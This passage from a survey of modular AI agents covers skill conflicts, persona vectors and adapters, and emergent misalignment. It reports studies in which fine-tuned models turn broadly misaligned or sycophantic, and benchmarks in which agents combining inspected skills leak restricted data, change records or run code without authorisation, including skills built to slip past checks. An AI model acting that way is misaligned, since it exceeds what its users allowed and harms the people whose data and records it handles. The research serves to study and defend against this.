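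Razmara and colleagues also used a steering vector inside three small models to try to change which skill won. The vector made the other skill win in 38 to 49% of takeovers, but it made the model follow both skills in at most 13% of outputs.

These skills are artificial, and each has an unusually clear example of its own format. The effect also varied by job, and it affected at most 19% of database queries, where the two sets of rules applied to different parts of the query. Razmara and colleagues reanalysed the public data from *One Skill Too Many* and found that runs with both skills met the first skill's exclusive requirements about 8 percentage points less often than runs with that skill alone, a much smaller drop than in their own benchmark. They used Opus 5.5 to write merged files but didn't test whether it would ignore one skill when given two, so takeovers may be less common with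 the newest models.

### Effects outside a module's scope

Skills can interfere with each other even when none of their rules conflict. Razmara and colleagues removed the worked examples from their pairs of skills, then the conflicting rules and the rules that needed careful arrangement. Four of six models still followed all three non-conflicting rules of both skills less often than their results with each skill alone would predict, by 24 to 33 points.

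Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, looked for a subtler version of the problem in a real agent, career-ops, which scores how well a job suits a candidate. The scoring rules and other instructions are text files that share one context. They edited text outside the scoring rules and measured the average change in the score:

Δ = average over all jobs of (score after the edit − score before it)

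If the modules were independent, Δ would be zero apart from random variation. Lin and Liu tested three edits on 12 job descriptions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each version of the prompt, including the original, three times per job, for 144 runs. The score measured how well the candidate's CV matched the job, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Edit | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
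| Adding "Professional Chef" to a table of job types | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Changing headings, emoji and the order of sections | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the chef entry had a detectable effect. None of the 12 jobs involved cooking, but the scores for 8 of them went up. The agent's final recommendation didn't change for any job, so a test that checked only recommendations would have missed the shift.

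This is weak evidence for interference between unrelated modules. The agent uses the table of job types before it scores the CV, and Lin and Liu chose this score because it depended most directly on the table. The edit was therefore relevant to how the score was produced, even though it was irrelevant to the jobs. The result also falls just short of significance at the 5% level, even before correcting for the three edits tested. The reported effect size of 0.63 across 12 jobs corresponds to a t-value of 2.18, and the threshold is 2.20. The other two intervals don't rule out effects of a similar size in the opposite direction.

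Their method is still useful because it shows how to test a change to one module. An engineer can keep the inputs fixed, edit one text file and compare the other modules' scores and final decisions. Testing every combination this way is impractical for a large library. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has more than 10,000 community skills, which could form about 50 million pairs.

### Merging skills rule by rule

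A more practical approach is to look for conflicts only among skills that people use together, and only between rules that could affect each other. *Arbiter* applies this to a single system prompt. Comparing all 56 of the prompt's blocks with one another under five tests would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 evaluations, but considering only blocks with related topics and suitable types of instruction leaves 100 to 200 pairs.

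SkillFusion uses similar filtering to merge several skills into one before the agent starts work. First, a language model splits each skill into separate rules and gives every rule a type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and a scope, which can be a kind of task, a stage of the work, a file type or a tool. The system also looks for rules implied by the skill's scripts, such as a rule to preserve existing formulas because a script won't work otherwise. Each rule keeps a link to its source.

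For the two spreadsheet skills, the first rule could become "use openpyxl", with the type "tool" and the scope "editing Excel files". The second could become "use only the standard library", with the same type and the scope "auditing Excel files".

Next, the system selects pairs of rules that might interact. Its basic test selects rules i and j if they have the same type τ and their scopes σ overlap:

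τᵢ = τⱼ and σᵢ ∩ σⱼ ≠ ∅

The spreadsheet rules have the same type but apply to different stages of work, editing and auditing. If the parser recorded those stages correctly, the basic test rejects the pair, and both rules can go into the merged skill with their conditions attached. If it recorded the standard-library rule as applying everywhere, that rule's scope overlaps with editing, and the system selects the pair. The full version also reconsiders rejected pairs when a type or scope is uncertain, when a rule applies everywhere, or when the wording is very similar.

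A language model then labels each selected pair as hard conflict, soft conflict, redundant or compatible, and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.65, a second call re-examines the pair with instructions to be sceptical. When the two calls disagree, a fixed rule decides between them and favours keeping an initial verdict of hard conflict.

The last main step resolves the conflicts. For a hard conflict, the system first tries routing, which means choosing a rule according to the task t:

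merged rule(t) = rule i if condition φ(t) holds, and rule j otherwise

For the spreadsheet skills, φ(t) is "the task is to edit the workbook". Huang and colleagues suggest merging the instructions so that the agent uses openpyxl to edit formulas and formatting, and the standard library to audit the workbook's structure. The office assistant could then inspect the March workbook with the standard library and use openpyxl only if the employee asked for a correction.

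Routing requires a real difference in scope, and the system's prompt forbids the model from inventing one. If both rules apply everywhere, the model has to make one the preferred option and the other a fallback. It may base this ranking on which option produces more correct results. That could be a mistake for the spreadsheet skills. If the company bans outside libraries for security reasons, "prefer openpyxl" breaks the ban, however well openpyxl works. A skill's text may not include the reason for a rule, so someone who knows the reason should check these rankings.

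The system resolves soft conflicts by writing a more general rule that satisfies both originals. For example, the rules about short code and extensive comments could become "keep the code short and explain it in a comment above each function". A separate check compares the new rule with each original, and if either comparison fails, the system uses routing or ranking instead. When rules are redundant, it keeps the more specific version. It then shortens the merged skill and writes a new description so that the agent can still find it for any task that would have matched one of the original skills.

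Huang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, with five public skills for each. They compared it with a simpler three-call merge, in which a language model rewrote the skills, criticised the result and revised it. The table describes the merge for each benchmark and the gain in task success over the three-call version.

| | SpreadsheetBench Verified | WebArena-Verified | SWE-bench Verified |
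|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Spreadsheets | Web browsing | Software repair |
| Number of tasks | 400 | 812 | 500 |
| Rules in the five skills | 160 | 78 | 108 |
| Pairs examined | 1,800 | 420 | 360 |
| Hard conflicts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soft conflicts | 190 | 37 | 12 |
| Redundant pairs | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Rules kept or covered | 147 | 74 | 103 |
| Gain over three-call rewrite (points) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

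All three gains were statistically significant across three repeated runs. But each result comes from a single merged file, so the intervals don't show how much the outcome would vary if the system merged the same skills again. The merge also cost 75 to 89% more than the three-call rewrite, although users pay this only once for each set of skills.

Hard conflicts were rare in these public skills, so resolving them is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The simpler rewrite also kept nearly as many rules (143, 71 and 100 on the three benchmarks). The advantage may instead come from keeping each rule's conditions. In a review of 30 failures of the simpler rewrite, the most common problems were missing scopes (nine cases) and vague compromises (seven). In a separate test on Python problems, removing SkillFusion's standard format for scopes lowered success from 79.9% to 76.8%, the largest drop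 from any change to its components.

Comparing more rules didn't necessarily help either. Human reviewers judged 60 of 300 pairs incompatible. The basic test missed 24 of these, and reconsidering some of the pairs it had rejected recovered 14. Examining every pair missed only five but raised 24 false alarms, compared with nine for the full system. It also lowered task success on spreadsheets from the full system's 48.8% to 45.7%, perhaps because it changed rules that already worked together.

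Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each type of conflict by testing synthetic skills on the same Python problems. Success was 82.3% with one skill. It fell to 77.6% with soft conflicts, 75.8% with redundant rules, 71.6% with hard conflicts and 63.1% with all three. In another test, when the number of rules in four skills increased from 20 to 140, success fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with the unmerged skills, but only from 82.5% to 70.8% with the merged one. These skills came from deliberately contrasting instructions, so the benefit of merging is probably smaller for an ordinary library.

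### Should an agent merge, block or choose?

Merging is most useful when the user wants the rules of both skills. A company might require a risk line in every commit message while a team requires a ticket number, and a merged skill can include both. Razmara and colleagues object to blocking because it discards the second skill's rules. Their objection holds when the user wants both skills' rules, but Yan and colleagues assumed that the user wanted only the intended skill. If a project forbids commits and the second skill tells the agent to commit, a merge would have to drop one of the instructions anyway. Blocking the second skill is simpler, and a permission setting in the harness would enforce the ban more reliably than either skill. Neither study tested both blocking and merging on the same tasks.

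Choosing a single skill for each task is a more plausible alternative to merging. Huang and colleagues ran each of their five skills separately and counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the best skill in hindsight this way beat the merged skill. The software skills covered testing, refactoring, security and code style, and many repairs may need only one of these. The merged skill did better on the spreadsheet and web tasks, which suggests that some of those tasks benefited from more than one skill.

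No agent can choose with hindsight, and the comparison also counts lucky successes. If five skills each had an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, even if none was better suited to it. A router that had to choose before the work began did worse than the merged skill on all three benchmarks. The SWE-bench result still shows room for better selection, but part of the gap may be impossible to close.

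Merging also makes the skills less modular. When one skill gets a new version, someone has to repeat the merge and test the result. Putting a joint example at the end of each file keeps the two skills separate, but each file then contains an example written for use with the other skill, much like a soft prompt retrained to work with one other skill. An engineer who removes one skill would have to edit the other.

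The merged file is readable, unlike a merged adapter, and SkillFusion's links show where each rule came from. This matters because merging can lose rules. In the spreadsheet skills, 13 of the 160 original rules were neither kept nor covered by another rule. Success on the benchmark doesn't show whether any of the 13 mattered to the people who wrote them, so someone should read the list of missing rules before the merged skill replaces the originals.

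## Can a personality be replaced without changing what the agent can do?

Suppose the company wants its office assistant to be formal instead of chatty. An engineer replaces the personality and expects everything else to stay the same. The audit should find the same errors in the March expenses, and the assistant should refuse the same requests.

How likely a new personality is to change what the agent can do depends on which part of the personality changes. Personality includes tone (how the agent phrases its replies), preferences about how to help (such as explaining an answer or guiding the user towards it), values (what it treats as right or wrong) and refusals (which requests it turns down). Most experiments instead use the Big Five traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which cut across these categories. For example, an agreeable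 assistant may sound warmer and may also be more willing to accept a doubtful expense claim.

### A file, a vector or an adapter

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, keeps its personality in a text file called SOUL.md. According to *Personality & SOUL.md*, the harness scans the file for malicious instructions, shortens it if necessary and puts it at the start of the system prompt. Project instructions, such as coding conventions and file paths, go in a separate file, AGENTS.md. Hermes looks for SOUL.md only in its own home folder, so the personality stays the same when the user switches projects. Typing "/personality teacher" adds a temporary personality at the end of the prompt. A sub-agent can use a built-in default identity instead of SOUL.md.

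Replacing such a file is easy, but keeping it free of instructions about how to do the work is harder. The sample SOUL.md in the documentation describes a pragmatic senior engineer. Some of its instructions concern tone, such as avoiding hype. Others, such as preferring simple systems and treating edge cases as part of the design, would change the code the agent writes. Replacing the file to get a friendlier voice would also remove this engineering advice. The model also reads SOUL.md and AGENTS.md in the same context, so editing one can affect how the model uses the other.

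A steering vector for a personality trait, often called a persona vector, adds no text to the context. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made ten of these, one for each end of the Big Five traits, using a method from Chen and colleagues (2025). For each trait, a language model writes 40 questions and five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt might tell the model to favour established methods, and its opposite to favour new ones. The model to be steered then answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each. The harness adds this vector at one layer with a chosen strength. Feng and colleagues tested the vectors on the other half of the questions and used GPT-4.1-mini to score each trait from 0 to 100. At a strength of 1, the "outgoing" vector raised the score for its trait from 45.4 to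 85.0 on Qwen2.5-7B.

However, text in the context can cancel the effect of a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model read ten statements about extraversion and chose the five that fitted it best. Steering changed its choices, but when the system prompt included a character description, the model followed the description however strong the steering was. An engineer who wants a vector to replace a personality file therefore has to delete the file as well.

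The third option is to change the weights. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 dialogues for each end of each trait, then subtracted the original weights to get a task vector for each personality. Adding these vectors at different strengths moved the model's agreeableness score between 1.1 and 4.9 on a five-point scale. The vectors also worked on other models with the same base. Adding the extraversion vector to a model trained to play Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9.

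Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained LoRA adapters for four styles: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Each adapter learns from its own answers. A second model generates a comment on what to change in an answer. The frozen base model then receives the comment and a description of the style, and training moves the adapter's next-token probabilities towards the base model's. Training skips answers that need no correction. The finished adapter needs no style description in the context, and a router chooses which adapters to load for each request.

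In comparisons judged by a model, this system had a win rate of 61.7% against one that put the descriptions in the prompt. Both systems used the same router, so the difference comes from the adapters.

### Adding and subtracting traits

A personality usually has several traits, so a library of trait modules is useful only if the modules still work when combined. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding their "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, separately and together. They also measured how careless the answers seemed.

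| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Each vector did almost as much to its own trait in the combination as it did alone. The side effects added up too. The inventive vector raised the careless score by 0.7 and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, so the expected score for the combination is

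2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2

which is exactly what the researchers measured. An engineer could have predicted the result from tests of each vector alone. But a predictable side effect can still be unwanted, and nobody who asks for an inventive, nervous character for a story necessarily wants one that sounds four times as careless. (The score measures how careless the answers sound, which may differ from how many mistakes they contain.)

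Most of the side effect comes from the nervous vector, which points partly in the same direction as the careless vector. Their cosine similarity is 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned this association from texts in which anxious people are also inattentive. The similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, which would require similarities close to 0.

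Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, worked out what such overlaps imply in theory. Suppose an engineer adds one trait vector at full strength and a second at strength λ, and ρ is their cosine similarity. If ρ is zero or positive, both traits appear once λ reaches about

λ ≥ 1 − ρ

plus an error term. With a similarity of 0.6, the second vector needs only about 0.4 of its usual strength, because the first already does part of its work. If ρ is negative, no value of λ expresses both traits well. Calm and careless have a similarity of −0.71, so according to the theory, a calm but careless character is out of reach by this method. The proof assumes that a trait's score changes almost linearly with small changes to the activations.

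That assumption may not hold for larger changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or the use of emoji, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a second vector lowered the average style score by 15.7 to 40.1 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors at once, most methods left little or no trace of the requested styles.

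Subbiah and colleagues removed the overlap between the vectors by subtracting from the second vector the part that points along the first. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score still fell by 28.5 points, and the text scored only 36.8 out of 100 for coherence. Another method scales all the vectors to the same length and averages them. At one layer, this kept coherence at 97.0 but lowered the style score by 40.1 points.

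These results seem to contradict the sum in Feng and colleagues' table, but the two groups used different vector strengths. Subbiah and colleagues first tuned each vector to express its style as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent, which left little room to add a second vector without losing coherence. Feng and colleagues added both vectors at a strength of 1, well below the point where the nervous vector reached its full effect. The side effects of two vectors may therefore equal the sum of their separate effects when the changes are mild, but not when they are strong. Neither group tested the same pair of vectors across the whole range of strengths.

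Merged weights had similar limits. When Sun and colleagues added a vector of weight changes for one personality trait to a model, the strength they set correlated with the measured trait score at more than 0.9. When they added the vectors for all five traits to the same model, the correlation fell to 0.58, or to 0.65 if they randomly dropped half of each vector's changes and enlarged the rest. Describing the traits with adjectives in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83. The merged models also became worse at following instructions when the strengths of the five vectors added up to more than 2.

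Subtracting vectors worked even less well. Subtracting a vector for low extraversion should have made the model more outgoing, but its extraversion score fell from 2.80 to 2.75. The paper describes this kind of subtraction as raising the scores, but its table shows lower scores for all five traits. The model also began to answer personality questions with disclaimers that it was an AI and had no feelings. Sun and colleagues concluded that subtracting a vector removes some general conversational ability along with the trait. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the disclaimers and the overlap between the vectors, without measuring conversational ability directly.

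Suppose training on outgoing dialogues changes the model by (3, 1), where the first number is general conversational style and the second is extraversion, and training on quiet dialogues changes it by (3, −1). Subtracting the quiet vector from the model changes it by (−3, 1), which raises extraversion but also reduces conversational style. Subtracting the quiet vector from the outgoing one gives (0, 2), which changes only extraversion. Persona vectors use the second kind of subtraction, because both sets of answers they compare are ordinary conversation.

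Shen and colleagues use the same idea to combine adapters. To make the assistant warm and concise, they include the opposite styles too, with the weights

chosen style: 1/4 + λ/2

opposite style: 1/4 − λ/2

If λ is 1 for both pairs of styles, the merged adapter is 0.75 warm − 0.25 impersonal + 0.75 concise − 0.25 thorough. The judge preferred the warm and concise mixture to the warm adapter in 89% of comparisons and to the concise one in 72%. The benefit was less clear for other combinations. For requests that called for a warm and thorough answer, the judge preferred the mixture to the thorough adapter alone in only 47% of comparisons.

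### Does a new personality change how well the agent works?

These adapters barely lowered scores on general benchmarks. The base model scored 93.2% on GSM8K's school maths problems, and the system with adapters scored 93.0%. Adding the adapters lowered the score from 67.2% to 66.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and from 86.5% to 85.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. None of these drops was statistically significant. However, the router loads no adapter when a request expresses no preference about style, so the base model may have answered some of the benchmark questions by itself.

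Feng and colleagues' test has a similar problem. Their system chooses the strength of each trait before every reply, and on MMLU, an earlier set of exam questions, it chose values close to zero. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence about how a strong personality affects knowledge. In role-play conversations, judges preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time overall, depending on the model, but only 48% to 61% of the time for depth and relevance.

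Personality prompts can have larger effects, even when they are irrelevant to the task. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that gave the model a role, such as an expert in maths. These roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but adding irrelevant details about the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Measures to prevent this worked only for the largest models they tested. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) is less favourable to expert roles and proposes activating a persona adapter only for requests where it helps.

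Agents that use tools are affected too. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents demographic identities that were irrelevant to their tasks. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19% with some racial identities, and DeepSeek V3's performance changed by similar amounts. Performance on operating-system and database tasks was more stable, usually within 2 to 5% of the result without an identity. This is somewhat reassuring for the spreadsheet skill, though both models are now old.

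These experiments compare the same task with and without a persona, so the persona must have caused the average difference. It is harder to tell whether the personality or just the additional text is responsible. For example, *PTCBENCH* (2026) identified the descriptions of places and events that shifted a model's measured personality the most, then gave the model reasoning tests with those descriptions in the context. Accuracy rose on some tests and fell on others, but a paragraph about an unrelated event could distract the model without changing its personality. A steering vector avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same.

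In steering experiments, some abilities are hard to separate from personality. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) tested a model on social and professional tasks with its conscientiousness steered down, left unchanged or steered up.

| Task | Steered down | Unchanged | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Ethical competence | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Managing responsibilities | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

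Conscientiousness is by definition a tendency to plan, control impulses and follow rules, so the change in these scores is unsurprising. Other traits involve trade-offs. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), increasing openness improved creativity and adaptability but worsened the management of responsibilities. Increasing agreeableness helped with anger and ethical questions but slightly worsened performance on tasks that required assertiveness. Auditing expenses requires both care and a willingness to contradict people, so the office assistant's new personality could affect its audits even if its arithmetic stays the same.

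Training a model to be warmer can accidentally make it less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used training answers that a language model had rewritten in a caring, informal style, under instructions to preserve every fact and all technical accuracy. The models trained on these answers still became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A maths benchmark might not reveal the sycophancy, because its questions rarely include a user's mistaken belief about the answer. In ordinary use, an employee might write "I'm fairly sure the March total is right" when the total is wrong.

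### When a skill changes the personality

Training a skill can also alter the personality. In an extreme case discovered in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment (summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

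Two controls help explain the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the training requests never asked for insecure code, and that a model trained on secure code didn't change in this way. The second control used the same insecure code but presented it as teaching material, for example for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

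One explanation is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about the kind of person who wrote them. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, and training strengthens that character's other habits. The same code from a security teacher isn't evidence of malice. Another explanation is that the directions in the network that training changes happen to control both the code and unrelated behaviour, with no inference about the author.

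*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traced the broad misalignment to a small set of directions that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the activations during training prevented the misalignment, and adding them to the untouched model produced it. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment. The skill training therefore seems to activate a character that the base model could already play, which makes it hard to separate a skill module from a personality module inside the same weights.

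Other researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists these studies and adds that harmless data can have similar effects. For instance, training on outdated bird names can shift the identity a model adopts.

The character a model takes on depends on its training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice tends to make them give directly harmful recommendations. The paper's benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also checks capability and coherence, because a model that has only become worse at answering can look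 misaligned. Earlier measurements were sensitive to this decline, to the choice of judge, and to the score at which an answer counted as misaligned.

Training on narrow data alone, as these experiments do, is more realistic for a skill adapter than for a complete model. Developers rarely train a whole model this way, so it is fair to object that experiments about general assistants should mix in ordinary examples. But a skill adapter is supposed to have narrow training data. An audit adapter, for example, might be trained only on a firm's past reports. If those reports routinely overlooked managers' expenses, the adapter might learn traits from them as well as a reporting format.

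### Detecting and repairing the shift

Persona vectors offer a way to check for this before training. The method comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works. An engineer passes a training answer through the base model and measures how far its activations lie along v, the vector for an unwanted trait such as sycophancy. The engineer then compares this with the base model's own behaviour:

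shift = (h_sample − h_base) · v / |v|

A large positive shift means that training on the sample is likely to strengthen the trait. According to the textbook, measuring this shift can catch samples that a language model checking the text would classify as harmless. Measuring the same projection while the finished agent runs can reveal a change in its personality.

The method depends on the quality of the vectors, and Subbiah and colleagues found that many of theirs had much weaker effects on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to make them. They warn that the vectors may be equally unreliable for monitoring text unlike those questions. For example, a sycophancy vector made from casual questions might miss sycophancy in an audit report.

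The same vectors can limit the damage during training. In preventative steering, an engineer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this with datasets that encouraged unwanted traits. Without steering, the share of answers with the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the traits.

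Steering a model after the damage has occurred is also a partial repair, since it can restore one value without fully restoring the rest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model raised its honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, which is well above the original score. However, 20.8% or 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

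More training on good examples can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models did much better on standard tests, but some of the misalignment returned when the system prompt was about coding. An engineer who adds a skill therefore has to test the personality while the agent is using that skill, with prompts similar to the skill's training data. In tests of merged skills, the training template instead hid most of the interaction. Testing both familiar and unfamiliar prompts would cover both cases.

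### Which parts can change alone?

Tone is the easiest part of a personality to replace. The warm, impersonal, concise and thorough adapters changed it with little measurable loss of ability, and a text file can do the same if it contains no instructions for how to do the work. The results on warmth training are a reason to test separately whether the agent still contradicts users who are wrong.

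Some preferences about how to help also seem replaceable. Shen and colleagues trained one adapter to explain and demonstrate, and another to ask questions and let the student reason. In lessons where a simulated student's preference changed partway through, a router switched adapters in response to the student's replies. The simulated students made no complaint in 76.7% of their replies, compared with 79.2% for a system given the change in advance. The system with the router also made fewer factual errors than one with persona prompts, as judged by a separate model. Real students might react differently, and a lesson that pleases a student doesn't necessarily teach more. Technical preferences, like the one for simple systems in SOUL.md, are different because they are meant to change the work.

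The evidence that a personality can be replaced without changing the agent's values is much weaker. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) used prompts to vary the Big Five traits, especially conscientiousness and agreeableness. Scores on safety benchmarks changed by 20 to 40 percentage points, while general capability stayed largely the same. An engineer who tested only capability would wrongly conclude that the personality was a separate module. Setting every trait to a medium level slightly improved honesty and safety, so a neutral default may be a sensible precaution.

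An engineer also can't rely on the model's original training to protect its values. In Feng and colleagues' first test, a vector for self-interest raised that trait only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100. They attribute the small increase to safety training. But on another model, with different questions, their vector for the same end of the agreeableness scale scored 4.75 out of 5.

Steering personality traits unintentionally changed how often a model refused harmful requests. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of harmful requests while steering one trait at a time. It gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of them without steering, 29.8% with the inventive vector, 29.1% with the careless vector, 21.1% with the nervous vector and 20.5% with the consistency vector. These differences are modest, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. The nervous vector made the model sound more careless but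 refuse more harmful requests, while the careless vector made it refuse fewer, so a vector's side effect on another trait was a poor guide to its side effect on safety.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* also found signs of overlap between persona vectors and refusals. The side effects mostly improved safety. The exception, sycophancy on a Llama model, may be partly chance because each condition had only one run. More refusals aren't always an improvement, since an assistant can start refusing harmless requests too.

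A refusal written in a personality file is lost when that file is replaced. If the rule against approving expenses without a receipt appears only in the chatty personality's file, switching to the formal personality removes it. That rule belongs in the audit skill or, better, in a check that the harness enforces whichever personality is loaded.

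## Can modules that each pass inspection make an unsafe agent?

Suppose the company moves the rule about receipts into the audit skill and has someone inspect every skill before installing it. The assistant can still break the rule by combining two skills that an inspector would find nothing wrong with separately. The audit skill marks a taxi claim as within the spending limit and leaves the missing receipt to a manager. The payment skill tells the assistant to pay claims that have passed review. The assistant mistakes the audit result for a completed review and pays the claim.

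In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a conflict of skills. They count a run as one only if the agent breaks a rule of its task, every skill involved has passed a security check of its files, and the record of the run shows that one skill's output, reused by another, contributed to the violation. Unlike the hard and soft conflicts between instructions, a conflict of skills doesn't require two rules that disagree.

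### How a restriction gets lost

Their main example concerns software deployment, the process of putting a new version of a program into service. One skill checks the status of a deployment, a second collects materials for reproducing a failure, and a third runs the project's validation steps. The materials can include a package of code that somebody submitted. Collecting the package is harmless, and the permission covers only that. But the third skill receives the package without this limit, so the agent may run the package's code during validation, which nobody has authorised.

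The researchers identified four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the first, information loses its restrictions when an agent copies or summarises it. One test agent prepared a packet about a job candidate for an outside partner. It used one skill to find the relevant files, another to turn them into a report and a third to submit the packet. The packet still contained internal review conclusions and an exception to the salary band.

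The same run illustrates the second mechanism, in which one skill converts material into a form another skill can use. The submission skill could not collect internal evidence itself, but the report supplied it in a format the partner's system accepted.

In the third mechanism, the agent treats an assessment as permission. Another test agent used one skill to judge how well a candidate suited a job and a second to recommend a final interview. It then used a third to move the candidate to that stage in the company's recruitment system, which recorded that the agent had no valid authorisation.

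The fourth mechanism is a change of target, in which material or approval meant for one person or action is used for another. In one run, an agent gathered documents relevant to scheduling a review and submitted them to an external workspace, even though the request included an explicit warning that relevance was not enough to show that the recipient was authorised. A written warning in the context was therefore not a reliable safeguard.

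To check whether the combination was responsible, the researchers wrote 60 tasks around handoffs they suspected of being unsafe. Agents with all the skills for a task broke its rules in 41 of 60 runs (68%), compared with 5 of 60 (8%) for agents with only one of those skills. Each group completed 55 tasks, so a test of task success alone would have rated them equal.

This is good evidence that combining skills can cause violations, but a poor guide to how often that happens in practice, because the requests named the skills or steps to use. An agent with only one skill may also have lacked an easy way to take the forbidden action.

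### How often do agents with ordinary skills break the rules?

In the study's larger benchmark, the agent chooses which skills to use. The benchmark has 288 office tasks, split equally among recruiting, finance, IT and general business. For each field, the researchers took 49 to 73 public skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and kept only skills that had passed the file check. The requests described what the user wanted without mentioning any skill.

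Each task tested for one of three violations: leaking restricted information, changing a record without authorisation, or running code without authorisation. A language model judged the runs and counted a violation only if the forbidden effect occurred, not if the agent merely recommended the action or prepared a command for it.

Five models each attempted all 288 tasks once in each of three harnesses, for a total of 4,320 runs. They broke the rules in 1,513 runs, or 35.02%. The rate ranged from 17.36% for Qwen3.6 in the OpenCode harness to 52.43% for DeepSeek-V4 in OpenHands, so the model and the harness both affect the rate a great deal.

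The benchmark doesn't show how much of the 35.02% is due to combinations of skills, because it has no runs without skills and none with a single skill. A model could send a restricted file to the wrong person by using the harness's own tools or by following just one skill. In about 10% of the runs, the agent didn't open any skill file. Running the same tasks without skills would show how many violations the models commit anyway, and running them with one skill at a time would help separate the effect of single skills from that of combinations.

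Adding skills didn't always raise the violation rate. In OpenClaw, the rate fell from 31.94% to 26.39% when the researchers added a few randomly chosen ordinary skills, though they tried only one random selection. But when they added a few skills that were intended to cause violations and had all passed inspection, the rate across the whole benchmark rose from 35.02% to 58.45%.

The tasks, models and permissions stayed the same in that comparison, so the added skills are the likely cause of the increase. It is less certain that every new violation came from a handoff between skills. In 1,162 pairs of runs, the agent followed the rules without the added skills but broke them with those skills. The reverse happened in 150 pairs. The researchers used GPT-5 to look for a handoff involving an added skill in each of the 1,162 new violations, and it found one every time. Agents vary from run to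 run, so some of these violations were probably due to chance, and GPT-5 may have attributed violations to handoffs too readily.

### Checking actions instead of combinations

There are too many combinations of modules to inspect every one. A marketplace with 10,000 modules needs 10,000 single checks, but those modules form 49,995,000 pairs, which would take about 95 years to test at one minute each. The deployment example involves three skills, and there are about 167 billion possible sets of three. Ding (2026) makes the same argument about adapters in *Colluding LoRA* and concludes that a repository of that size can't test every combination before release.

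A single company has fewer combinations to check, because it only needs to consider the skills it has installed. The 49 recruiting skills in the benchmark form 1,176 pairs, which an engineer could test automatically, but a pair that is safe on one task may be unsafe on another. Scanning the files of a whole collection together takes less work, but it didn't detect the added risk in the benchmark. A scanner from Cisco gave each of the four original collections one high-severity warning, and gave the same number after the researchers added the skills that raised the violation rate.

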